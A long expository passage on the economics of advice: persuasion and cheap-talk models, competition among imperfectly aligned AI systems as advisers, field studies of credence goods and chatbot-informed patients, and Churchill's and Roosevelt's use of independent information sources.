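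They use the model to explain why new leaders keep some of their predecessors' officials and replace others, as when President Obama kept Robert Gates as defence secretary. Such cases illustrate the model but do not test it. In a version where the leader does not know the expert's bias, she may at first consult only the expert, then add the loyalist once she thinks the expert is more likely to share her views.

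#### Why a leader may prefer a less able adviser

In that model, the leader would always choose the better-informed of two honest advisers. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, show that she may do better with a less competent adviser. Their adviser can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. He prefers policy to stay near the status quo, and the leader rewards him if he reports something.

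The more competent the adviser, the more his report moves policy, and so the more he dislikes the result. Suppose he wants no change, and his loss is the square of any change the leader makes. Suppose also that the right policy is normally distributed around the status quo with a variance of 1. If the reward for reporting is worth 0.5, he reports only when she would change policy by less than about 0.71. Otherwise he says nothing, and she leaves policy unchanged.

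| Share of the leader's uncertainty his evidence could remove | How often he reports it | Share he actually removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 84% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 68% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 52% | 8.1% |

An adviser who knows everything is the least useful in the table, because he withholds the evidence that would justify a large change. This effect occurs with a single adviser. Denisenko and colleagues note that Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found a separate effect in panels, where making one member better informed can cause others to reveal less.

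Requiring an adviser to disclose evidence helps if he already has it. If he can choose whether to collect it, a competent adviser may decide not to, since the leader would learn whatever he found. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that in this case the leader should require disclosure only from less competent advisers.

### Competition between AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply the idea of rival advisers to AI. A user can consult several AI systems, and each system's maker fixes its behaviour in advance, much as an adviser does under Bayesian persuasion. The makers want different things, and none of them need want what the user wants. Her interests only have to match some weighted average of theirs. (Mathematicians call the set of all such averages a convex hull.)

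They illustrate the condition with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Out of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the judge convicts and nothing if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge if the judge acquits and nothing if she convicts. Neither lawyer shares the judge's aims, but their payoffs always add up to hers.

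Having both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer is not enough if each ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no other information would convict everybody. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for the 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones, which makes the judge just willing to acquit all 60. The judge then gets 60 verdicts right, the same number as if she had convicted everyone without advice. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer into account would reveal which 30 of those defendants were guilty.

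Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this game the judge gets all 90 verdicts right. If she did worse than she would with a perfectly honest adviser, the advisers' payoffs would also add up to less, so at least one would gain by becoming perfectly honest. If the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs differs from the user's payoff by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. The basic version of the theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could tell her the best action. That assumption is not needed if she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

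#### What the condition requires

Another of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. If every possible treatment is a drug from one of the companies, the companies' preferences for their own drugs cancel out on average.

The companies' biases do not cancel if the best treatment may be no drug at all, because competition gives neither company a reason to correct their shared bias toward prescribing a drug. Suppose two companies each value a sale of their own drug at 0.2. On average, they then value a prescription for either drug 0.1 more than the doctor does, and value no drug exactly as she does. The best available match has an ε of 0.05, so the theorem guarantees only that she will get within 0.1 of the ideal.

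The paper's tests mostly check whether a good weighted average exists. In one, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and its ratings stood for the user's values. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 reworded instructions, to represent 100 imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single one. A test on film ratings by real people gave a reduction of 71% or more. A simple average did badly and was worse than the best single system on films. On opinion polls, weighted averages of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than any one model did.

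They also simulated the game with up to six advisers, using small payoff tables, and the user never did worse than the theorem predicts. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought her a significant gain. These simulations assume that the makers reach an equilibrium and that the user interprets everything correctly. Collina and colleagues accept that such equilibria are hard to compute, that real users differ in what they want, and that future AI systems may adapt to each other instead of having fixed behaviour.

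#### Copies and near-copies

Several copies of one model with the same instructions meet the condition only if a single copy does, because any weighted average of identical aims is the same aim. Copies with different instructions can differ more, as the tests with GPT-4.1 mini show. In the ethics test, however, the same model also supplied the user's values, so any bias it has under every set of instructions could not show up as an error.

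Models from different companies are a harder case. Collina and colleagues suggest that if each company tries to match its model to the user's values and its errors are random, the errors will average out. With three actions, three states, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives 295 models with independent errors as enough to guarantee this. There are far fewer leading AI companies than that. If the companies train on similar data with similar methods, their models share part of each error, and that part stays in the average however many models she uses, like the rs² term in the formula for correlated errors.

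The correlations that Spiro and Kim and colleagues measured concern mistakes about facts, so they do not settle the matter. Two companies' models could get the same questions wrong even if the companies wanted quite different things. The companies may also share aims, such as getting people to use AI more, and competition would not remove them, just as it does not remove drug companies' shared preference for selling some drug rather than none.

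Shared mistakes also limit the theorem. In the model, all the AI systems have the same information, and competition at best gets them to reveal everything relevant in it. If something is missing from that information, the user can learn it only from her own sources.

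## Whether the adviser can foresee the decision-maker's information

An adviser can adjust to a decision-maker's other sources only if he knows something about them. The mayor's engineer knew how accurate her survey was but not its result, and the school knew just as much about the employer's interviews. Yet the survey hurt the mayor, while a modestly accurate interview helped the employer, so other assumptions must matter too.

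| Example | Can the adviser commit? | What he knows about her information | When she gets it | Substitute for his advice, or complement? | Would she gain by promising not to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matysková and Montes's judge, who can order inquiries | Yes | What it costs her | After his evidence | Substitute | No, though with more than two actions she sometimes would |
| Kolotilin's employer, who holds interviews | Yes | How accurate it is | After his evidence | Substitute | No |
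| Moreno de Barreda's mayor, who has a survey | No | How accurate it is | Before or after, unseen by him | Substitute | Yes |
| Kartik and colleagues' regulator, who has a second source | No, but he cannot fake evidence | How accurate it is | After his evidence | Substitute | Yes |
| Chiba and Hori's factory manager, who knows whether demand will rise or fall | No | That a rise and a fall are equally likely | Before his advice | Complement | No |

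The adviser's ability to commit best explains the last column, because it determines how much the decision-maker has to lose. Without interviews, the employer would have learned nothing of value from the school. The mayor and the regulator, however, lost useful information, and neither could credibly promise to ignore her other source.

A committed adviser benefits from knowing the content of the decision-maker's information as well as its quality. Its timing matters only if it changes what he knows when he speaks. A survey the mayor already has and one due next week affect the engineer in the same way if he has seen neither. A decision-maker's information can make an adviser more honest if it complements his advice, as the factory manager's does.

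The line between committed advisers and the rest is less sharp than the table suggests. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies an adviser who promises nothing, runs tests in private and shows only the results he likes, though he cannot fake one. Suppose he is selling a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys if she is at least 75% sure it is good. A good product always passes his test, and a bad one passes one time in five. He always has time for one test, and after each test there is a 50% chance that he has time for another. If he shows her a pass whenever he gets one, a bad product ends up with a pass one time in three. A customer who sees a pass is then exactly 75% sure the product is good, so she buys. This happens two-thirds of the time, which is as often as a seller who had committed to a public test could achieve.

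This works for any adviser who always wants the same action, as long as he can always run at least one test. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei use a stricter definition of equilibrium and find conditions under which he falls short. The customer in Arieli and Stewart's model also has no information source of her own.

### Telling the adviser what she knows

Suppose the mayor could show the engineer her survey before he spoke. Chen's *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* (2009) compares a signal that only the decision-maker sees with one that the adviser sees too. In one example, the state is between 0 and 1, the adviser's bias is 0.15, and the decision-maker's signal is either high or low. The chance of a high signal rises steadily from 25% when the state is 0 to 75% when it is 1. The losses below follow from the cut-offs Chen gives.

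| What the adviser knows | His cut-off between "low" and "high" | Decision-maker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She has no signal | 0.20 | 0.0433 |
| She has a signal, but he has not seen it | 0.18 | 0.0434 |
| Her signal reads low | 0.13 | 0.0475 |
| Her signal reads high | 0.25 | 0.0389 |

High and low readings are equally likely, so the decision-maker's loss averages 0.0432 if the adviser sees her signal. Her loss is almost the same if he doesn't see it, or if she has no signal. Had his cut-off stayed at 0.20, the signal would have lowered her loss to 0.0410, so his response cancels nearly all of the signal's value whether or not he sees it.

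An adviser who knows that the decision-maker expects a high state also knows that she will choose a high number if he reports "high". Exaggerating is then more likely to push her choice above what he wants, so he admits to low states more often. She therefore wants him to think her signal is high even when it is low. With a low signal, her loss would be 0.031 if he believed it was high and 0.048 if he knew the truth. He therefore has no reason to believe her, and telling him gains her nothing. Chen concludes that managers gain little by sharing their own views with subordinates before asking for advice. Proving what her signal is may not help either, because in some cases an adviser will say something useful only while he is unsure of it.

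The adviser's uncertainty can also change the kind of advice he gives. In another equilibrium of the same example, he reports only whether the state is extreme (below 0.109 or above 0.905) or somewhere in between. Chen compares this to an estate agent who says "it is up to you" about a very low or very high offer and presses the owner to accept anything in the middle. An agent who sees an extreme case expects the owner's own evidence to point the same way, so he can leave the decision to her. This advice barely helps the decision-maker, whose loss is 0.073, compared with 0.076 if she relied on her signal alone.

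In some settings, information that both sides see before the adviser speaks cannot hurt the decision-maker. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* proves this for cheap talk with only two states or only two actions, assuming that the two sides always reach the equilibrium that is best for her. With three or more of each, the information can hurt her. Chen (2012), in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games*, finds two classes of games in which a more informative public signal does not always help her, because the adviser may reveal less.

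Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, found something similar in a laboratory experiment where advisers could choose whether to disclose their information. When the public signal was more favourable, advisers disclosed less, and decision-makers who received no disclosure made guesses closer to the signal. The signal could leave decision-makers less informed than they would have been without it. This loss of information was greatest when the signal was moderately correlated with the adviser's information, enough to shift beliefs but too little to replace disclosure.

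### Seeing less of what the adviser does

A decision-maker can also gain by limiting how well she observes the adviser. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2020) gives the example of an executive who has to decide which of a firm's branches to close. Suppose there are 90 branches and 60 are viable. Each branch manager knows whether his branch is viable and decides whether to invest in new equipment, which makes sense only if it is. He gets 2 if the executive keeps his branch open, and another 1 if he makes the right investment decision, even if she closes the branch.

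If the executive sees who invests, she will close every branch whose manager doesn't. The managers of the 30 failing branches therefore invest too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. She learns nothing from their choices, keeps all 90 branches open and makes the right decision for 60 of them.

Suppose she sees only the reports of a neutral middle manager. He calls half of the branches that don't invest "bad" and everything else "fine". The manager of a failing branch who doesn't invest has an even chance of getting 3 or 1. That averages 2, the same as he would get from a pointless investment, so he is willing to be honest. She closes the 15 branches reported as bad. Of the 75 she keeps, 60 are viable, so she makes the right decision about 75 of the 90 branches.

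She could not do this by watching the branches herself and resolving to be lenient, because once she knew which 30 were failing she would want to close them all. Whitmeyer proves that when she has only two actions, choosing well what to observe serves her as well as a binding promise about how she will respond. It also guarantees that facts she gathers beforehand cannot hurt her. However, the scheme needs messages that are hard to fake. If managers only had to say whether their branches were viable, those with failing branches would lie whenever there was any chance of closure.

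A limit on the decision-maker's actions may have a similar effect. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, describe a professor who praises two students equally until the hiring committee tells him that it can interview only one. He then admits which is stronger, because he would rather the better one got the interview. They prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter quota never hurts the decision-maker if the adviser prefers suitable cases to unsuitable ones and the quota still allows every correct decision. With three states, a tighter quota can hurt her.

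### A second opinion the adviser can predict

Anyone can ask a widely available chatbot the question that a client is likely to ask it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an adviser who knows what the client's AI system will recommend but not whether she will consult it. The client starts with an estimate m, hears the adviser's recommendation x, and may also get the AI's recommendation y. Without the AI she decides on

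(m + Ax)/(1 + A),

and with it on

(m + Ax + Py)/(1 + A + P),

where A and P are how precise she believes the adviser and the AI to be, compared with her own first estimate. The adviser chooses x to bring her decision as close as he can to his target.

Suppose a consultant wants a city to spend 100 million on a bridge and knows that the AI will say 80 million. The official trusts the two equally and gives almost no weight to her own first estimate. Their formula gives these results, in millions:

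| Chance that she asks the AI | Consultant recommends | She spends, if she doesn't ask | She spends, if she asks | Consultant's average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | n/a | 0 |
| 50% | 104 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| 67% | 106.7 | 106.7 | 93.3 | 44 |
| 90% | 113.8 | 113.8 | 96.9 | 28 |
| 100% | 120 | n/a | 100 | 0 |

If the consultant knows for certain whether the decision-maker will ask the AI, he gets exactly what he wants. Otherwise he has to make one recommendation for both cases, and the result misses his target in each. The more likely she is to ask, the more he inflates his figure, which makes the miss smaller when she asks and larger when she doesn't. His expected loss is greatest when the two misses are equal, because beyond that point asking more often makes the smaller miss more common. This happens when the probability that she asks is (1 + t)/(2 + t), where t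 is the weight she gives the AI divided by the combined weight she gives the consultant and her own estimate. This probability rises from one half towards one as she trusts the AI more.

Suppose the AI is right and the bridge should cost 80 million. An official who always asks it spends 100 million, the same as one who never does. Even if she asks it two times in three, the best rate for her, her average squared error falls by only 11%. This result depends on her taking the consultant's figure at face value. If she knew he was inflating it, she would discount it, and he would face the same problem as the cheap-talk adviser.

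The adviser's counteraction can also help the client, since he may want her to reach the truth and the AI may be wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this with 69 people who made forecasts about city services. They adjusted the adviser's figure to cancel the AI's error, assuming that people weight the two sources equally and ignore their own first guess. The forecasts improved but were still off, partly because people gave their first guess about a third of the weight. The theory also implies that the adviser does worse when he can only partly predict the AI, or when the client trusts the AI more because she thinks it has private information about her case.

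### An adviser who plans for the worst

The consultant knows the odds of what the decision-maker will learn, but a prosecutor may not know whether the judge will call a witness, or what the witness knows. In the courtroom example, his best investigation left 60 defendants, half of them guilty, whom the judge was only just willing to convict. If a witness then identifies one of the guilty, slightly fewer than half of the other 59 are guilty, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor gets one conviction, although revealing everything would have secured 30.

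*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) models an adviser who guards against being wrong about the decision-maker's other sources. He first rejects every disclosure rule that could leave him with less than the best payoff he can guarantee. From the rest, he picks the rule that does best if his expectations about her sources are correct. In the courtroom example, only full disclosure passes the first step, so the judge gets all 100 verdicts right, even if no witness ever appears.

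Caution does not always lead to full disclosure. In their main example, 50 of 100 defendants are innocent, 25 have committed a misdemeanour and 25 a felony. The judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least two-thirds likely to be guilty, and gives the longest sentence if felony accounts for at least half of that likelihood. A prosecutor who is sure he is her only source of information could get the longest sentence for 75 people by grouping 25 innocent defendants with the 50 guilty ones. A cautious prosecutor clears all the innocent defendants but doesn't reveal which of the others committed felonies, and all 50 get the longest sentence. If a witness exposes the difference, the prosecutor is no worse off than if he had revealed it himself. He separates only those defendants whose grouping could leave him worse off than full disclosure if other evidence emerged.

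Sometimes the adviser's uncertainty about what the decision-maker knows does not change his best rule. An adviser who helps consumers by controlling what a monopolist learns about them does not need to guard against leaks, because a monopolist who knew everything would leave consumers with no gain anyway. Slight uncertainty may not matter in other cases either. Dworczak and Pavan cite Hu and Weng, who found that the ordinary best rule still holds when the adviser is only slightly unsure what the decision-maker knows. The adviser may also be able to reduce his uncertainty. In Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), he infers from other people's past decisions what the decision-maker could plausibly believe, and prepares for the worst case within that range.

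### Secret, unpredictable or visible

These models have conflicting implications for how an official should handle her sources. If her adviser can only talk, she does best when he doesn't know she has any. An engineer who didn't know about the mayor's survey would stay honest, and her loss would fall to 0.028 instead of rising to 0.071. This works only until he suspects that she has a survey, and a government office that regularly commissions surveys can hardly hide that it does.

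A decision-maker gains much less from being able to check a committed adviser's claims if he doesn't know she can. Suppose the judge can order inquiries at a price of 1, but the prosecutor thinks she can't. He brings the same evidence as before, and she inquires into 60 of every 100 cases. After fees, she gets the equivalent of 77 right verdicts per 100, compared with 89 if he knows. She should therefore publicise her ability to investigate, though she may still want to hide what she finds, as the employer with the 70% interview should hide her notes from the school.

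A decision-maker's unpredictability hurts the bridge consultant, who would lose nothing if the official had fixed habits, and it hurts the cautious prosecutor even more. It has little effect on an adviser who can only talk and who knows which way to exaggerate. But if the decision-maker controls what he observes, she can keep him from knowing which way to exaggerate. *Cheap talk with private signal structures* (Ivanov and Sam, 2022) shows that she can learn the whole truth, however large his bias, by secretly randomising between two signals, each of which would fully inform him if he knew which one he was seeing. Suppose he reads the state off a dial numbered from 0 to 1, and she has secretly tossed a coin to decide whether it runs forwards or backwards. A reading of 0.7 means that the state is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. If he reports 0.8, he raises her action in one case and lowers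 it in the other, so his best report is 0.7.

An official may deal with several kinds of adviser at once. She has reason to disclose her testing laboratory to a contractor who must file evidence and to keep it secret from an aide who only gives opinions, but the contractor and the aide may well talk to each other.

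## Whether better-informed clients get better advice in practice

Most of the advisers discussed so far come from theoretical models. Economists have also studied real taxi drivers, mechanics, estate agents and doctors, some of whose customers know far more than others. These experts usually sell the service they recommend, and customers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Economists call such services credence goods.

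### Taxi drivers, mechanics and estate agents

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens that varied what taxi passengers seemed to know. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who didn't seem to know the best route. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when the passenger seemed not to know the local tariff system. How rich the passenger looked made no difference. A passenger who knew the tariff but not the streets would therefore probably have paid the correct rate for too long a ride. Taxi drivers don't give advice, so the experiment shows only that a customer's knowledge restrains a seller.

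In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2013) had men and women phone car-repair shops for a quote on a new radiator for a 2003 Toyota Camry. The market price was $365, according to FI Magazine's *Women Better Negotiators Than Men, Study Concludes*. Shops quoted women more than men when callers seemed to know nothing about prices, but not when callers named the price they expected. Shops also quoted more to callers who named a higher price, so naming a price that was too high did not help. The study covers one repair, and a quote is only an opening offer, which some shops lowered when callers asked.

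Home sellers rely on estate agents to tell them whether to accept an offer. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, compared 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, about 3,300 of which were agents selling their own homes. After controlling for many housing characteristics, they found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

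A real estate agent's pay explains why he might hurry a client into selling. The commission is usually 6% of the price, and *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, calculates that the seller's agent keeps 1.5% of the price. If waiting would add 3.7% to the price of a $300,000 house, the owner would gain about $10,400 after commission. Her agent would gain about $170 and do much of the work of showing the house for another week and a half.

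Agents' own homes may be better kept, or agents may be more patient sellers, in ways that the listings don't record. But the gap was larger where agents had a larger information advantage, which is harder to explain by the condition of the house.

### Doctors as patients

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) examines births in hospitals where doctors have opposite financial incentives. In most American hospitals, an obstetrician earns more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. Some Californian hospitals belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that provides care itself. The HMO pays most of its doctors a salary and bears the cost of surgery, so the incentive there is to perform fewer caesareans. The study covers 582,528 first births in California between 1996 and 2005, all to couples in which at least one partner had a college degree. The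 mother was a doctor in 3,286 of these births. The table shows how many births ended in a caesarean.

| Hospital | Mother is a doctor | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Not owned by an HMO | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| Owned by an HMO | 31.0% | 26.1% |

After adjustment for age, health and other differences, mothers who were doctors were about 2 percentage points less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean in hospitals where surgery paid, and about 3.5 points more likely in hospitals where it didn't. The doctors' adjusted rate was the same in both kinds of hospital, while that of other mothers was higher where surgery paid. In the hospitals where surgery paid, the whole gap came from caesareans that the obstetrician proposed during labour, when the guidelines are least clear and there is no time for a second opinion. Doctors who gave birth in these hospitals also had fewer infections and fewer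 serious tears than other mothers.

In Texas records, which include the mother's specialty, doctors in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about 4 points below that of other mothers, but for doctors in other fields the difference was only about 1 point. This is evidence against the explanation that obstetricians simply take more trouble over colleagues. Doctors may still differ from other patients in ways the records miss, and only 520 of them gave birth in an HMO-owned hospital. Frakes and colleagues (2021) and Artmann and colleagues (2022), however, found that the medical knowledge of patients or their families had only limited effects on treatment.

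Johnson and Rehavi explain their results with a model in which an informed patient refuses an operation she doesn't need. The obstetrician isn't sure which patients are informed, and he dislikes recommending an operation to one who will see that it is unnecessary. In the simplest version of their formula, raising his estimate of the chance that she is informed from 25% to 50% cuts the distortion in his recommendations by two-thirds. This resembles the case of an adviser who tells the truth because he wants to seem honest. But birth records show which operation took place, not the conversation before it, so patients who are doctors may have received the same advice as other patients and turned it down.

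### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Few patients have medical training, but most can now ask an AI system. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested how this affects consultations. At a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025, they randomly selected 117 doctors and gave half of the patients who booked with them online a link to a medical chatbot. Their data cover 11,666 visits to these doctors and 6,010 visits to 62 other doctors, none of whose patients got the link.

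The chatbot attached a warning in 91% of cases where it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine and 88% where it mentioned antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a drug that harms someone can lead to a lawsuit, but an unnecessary test rarely does.

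Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so if the offer had no effect on the rest, using it lowered their chance of getting a prescription by about 27 points. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and prescriptions fell more among those who had prescribed most.

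Overprescribing is common in China, so this may be an improvement, but the study can't establish that because some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful and some of the extra tests wasteful. It does show that a patient's second source of information shifts her treatment towards that source's preferences, whether or not they match her interests.

Doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot. If doctors had become more careful with everyone in case a patient was well informed, those patients would have benefited too. But this was a weak test, because patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve visits to these doctors, and a doctor can probably tell within minutes who has read up on a complaint.

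Patients with access to AI were less satisfied with the consultation and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered the survey. The doctors thought that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly but complied less. In an earlier study, Currie and colleagues (2011) sent simulated patients to Chinese doctors. The doctors gave fewer unnecessary prescriptions to those who showed some knowledge of antibiotics, but were less courteous to them.

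### What laboratory games have tested

None of these studies could detect whether advisers had stopped giving honest advice, because they record prices and treatments and don't compare what an adviser says with what he knows. A laboratory experiment can make that comparison, since the experimenter sees both, but no published experiment seems to test Moreno de Barreda's prediction directly. Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey of cheap-talk experiments starts from the game in which only the adviser has private information, then covers variations in the language available, the payoffs and the number of players. The nearest evidence is Chen and Jin's experiment, in which advisers disclosed less when a public signal was already favourable, but those advisers chose whether to show their information, and the signal was not private to the client.

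An inexpensive direct test would have pairs of students play the mayor and her engineer, with and without the survey. The theory predicts that the survey will make the engineer lie and leave the mayor worse off, but if he dislikes lying enough to stay honest, the survey will help her. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that a client's own information stops an expert from advising honestly rests only on calculation.

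Laboratory evidence is more favourable to decision-makers who can buy information. In Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019), *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, experts chose how much effort to put into diagnosing a problem and also supplied the remedy. Some customers could pay to do their own research before seeing the expert, some could get a second opinion after the diagnosis, and some could do neither. The market was most efficient when customers could do their own research, and experts then also put more effort into their diagnoses. Efficiency improved further when research became cheaper.

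In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works less when his superior investigates for herself, perhaps because her research makes his irrelevant. An informed customer may have the opposite effect on an expert, since the customer still needs the expert and is better able to notice a careless diagnosis.

Customers in that experiment made the best decisions they could with the information they had bought. Professionals who combine their own evidence with advice don't always do so. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that these didn't help on average, though information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own evidence, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues analysed.

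That AI system had no stake in the diagnosis. Relying too heavily on one's own evidence could do more damage when the adviser is biased and can only talk, because it can make it safer for the adviser to exaggerate.

### Advisers who resent a second opinion

In nearly all the models, advisers mind being checked only because the check may change the decision. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, who study consumer behaviour, found that advisers may also take offence. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes their four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 people. The first used people with experience as advisers, and the others asked ordinary adults to imagine advising on travel, finance or nutrition. Participants read that a client they had advised had also consulted either another human adviser or an AI system.

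Participants were less motivated to work with the client who had asked the AI, and thought her less competent and less warm, even if she had used it only for background information. In the travel experiment, which Travel Weekly describes, the client had booked her last trip through another adviser, human or AI, and had come back to arrange a new one. Participants were less willing to spend time with her if the other adviser had been AI. *Revealed*, published by Spassova's own university, Monash, attributes the reaction to offence at being equated with a machine.

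These were imagined clients, and nobody measured whether the advice itself got worse. According to a press release on Medianet, Spassova expects the effect to be weaker when adviser and client have worked together for a long time. She doubts that it will fade as AI improves, because advisers will have more reason to fear for their jobs. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch et al., 2026), a trial registered in January 2026, should give better evidence. It randomly assigns doctors in online consultations to patients who mention a diagnosis from an AI, a diagnosis from an acquaintance, or no diagnosis, and measures the quality of the doctors' decisions.

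Spassova and Palmeira advise clients not to tell their advisers that they have consulted an AI. This is bad advice for a decision-maker who wants her checks to deter misleading recommendations, because the prosecutor brings better evidence only if he knows that the judge can investigate. If an office had a standing rule to check every recommendation over a certain value, advisers would know about the checks and might not take them personally, but these experiments didn't test such a rule.

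### Which decisions the evidence covers

These findings support the view that clients' ability to check advice restrains advisers who sell the service they recommend. The customers who gained could recognise a wrong price, route or operation, and many of them could refuse it. A government department buying software or commissioning a bridge is in much the same position, if it employs people who know what such things should cost. The repair shop findings suggest a risk for a department that reveals its budget, since a seller can design an offer around what the department expects to pay.

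The Sichuan experiment gives some support to the idea that a second adviser can substitute for a client's own knowledge, at least when the first adviser tends to oversell and the second is cautious. This evidence covers only how much influence the first adviser has. It is still unknown whether the patients' health improved.

Much policy advice concerns decisions unlike any in the field studies. A minister deciding how far to raise a tax, for example, usually has no market price to compare with, her adviser sells her nothing, and she must choose an amount. Moreno de Barreda's model predicts that a little knowledge could worsen the advice she gets on such a decision.

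## Leaders and legislatures that kept their own sources, or gave them up

A minister who has no market price to compare with the advice she receives can still employ people to check it. Several heads of government have done this, and historians can now read much of what those people reported.

### Churchill's figures and decrypts

When Winston Churchill became the minister in charge of the British navy in September 1939, each government department produced its own statistics and argued from them. A month later he asked Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and later Lord Cherwell, to assemble a group of economists who would work for him alone. According to the *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981), the group charted statistics, answered Churchill's questions at short notice, and read every Cabinet paper on economic matters to find points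 he might want to raise. Churchill kept the group outside the normal machinery of government when he became prime minister in May 1940.

The group collected few facts itself. It took its numbers from Cabinet papers, departmental reports and letters to officials, and reworked them for a reader who had no department to defend. That was enough to expose a serious error about bombing, where the air force had been relying on what crews said they had hit. In August 1941 D. M. B. Butt, one of the group's members, compared the crews' claims with photographs the bombers had taken. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Churchill sent the paper to the head of the air force and asked for urgent attention.

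Ministers resented it when Churchill challenged them with Lindemann's figures in Cabinet, and they answered with their own. Some meetings became acrimonious. Edward Bridges, the Cabinet Secretary, complained about the wasted time to Roy Harrod, an economist in Lindemann's group, and the two arranged for departments to appoint liaison officers. The National Archives trace the Central Statistical Office, which gave the whole government a common set of figures, partly to Lindemann's group. Common figures reduced arguments, but a mistake in them could reach every department at once.

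Lindemann had his own opinions, which few people could check. In March 1942 he told Churchill that bombing could make a third of Germans homeless within about a year. Henry Tizard, a rival scientific adviser, thought the estimate of damage was five times too high, but he had far less access to Churchill. Lindemann also doubted that Germany had a long-range rocket, but the first V-2 landed on London in September 1944. Alton and Latham-Jackson think it is hard to estimate what difference his numerical approach made overall.

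On military matters, Churchill often wanted the evidence itself. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German messages enciphered on Enigma machines, and commanders usually received summaries. The National Archives holds a *Letter to C requesting daily service of messages for Prime Minister PM* from September 1940 ("C" was the head of the Secret Intelligence Service). Gilbert (2010), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, writes that the material reached Churchill in locked boxes that only he had the key to. His private secretaries didn't know what was inside. When four codebreakers wrote to him directly in October 1941 that they were short of staff, he ordered that they get all they wanted and that his office report back to him.

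In May 1941 Churchill asked for the full text of a message about General Rommel's army in North Africa, because he found it "more impressive than paraphrase". The message described the German troops as "thoroughly exhausted" and forbade them to advance further without permission. He sent it to General Wavell, his commander in the Middle East. Wavell attacked that month and again in June, but both attacks failed.

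Reading the original text removes the summariser's bias, but the original author may be biased too. German commanders who wanted more fuel had a reason to overstate their shortages to Berlin. By December 1942 Churchill was allowing for the enemy's tendency to exaggerate difficulties to get supplies, according to a telegram quoted in Gilbert's *Churchill and Intelligence* (2011).

Decrypts were most useful when they gave facts that a commander could act on immediately. On 28 February 1943 one showed that Rommel was about to attack Medenine, in Tunisia, where a single division guarded the British supply lines. General Montgomery rushed 400 tanks forward. Rommel lost 52 of his 140 tanks on the first day, and the British lost none. Two years earlier, Churchill sent General Freyberg, in Crete, the text of German plans for a parachute landing, but the intelligence service told Freyberg not to act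 on it without another source. In Gilbert's account he had none, so he could not concentrate his defences at the airfield where the Germans would land. Other historians think he misread the messages and expected the main attack by sea.

### Roosevelt's informants

Franklin Roosevelt regularly went around the cabinet departments and ambassadors that advised him. Good Authority's *Where's that team of rivals* describes what scholars call competitive ad-hocracy, in which advisers have no fixed areas of responsibility and may be working on the same assignment without knowing it. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, in *Presidential Power* (1960), quotes one of Roosevelt's aides, who would spend days finding out about some complicated business, only to discover that the president already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. After that had happened once or twice, the aide said,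 "you got damn careful about your information".

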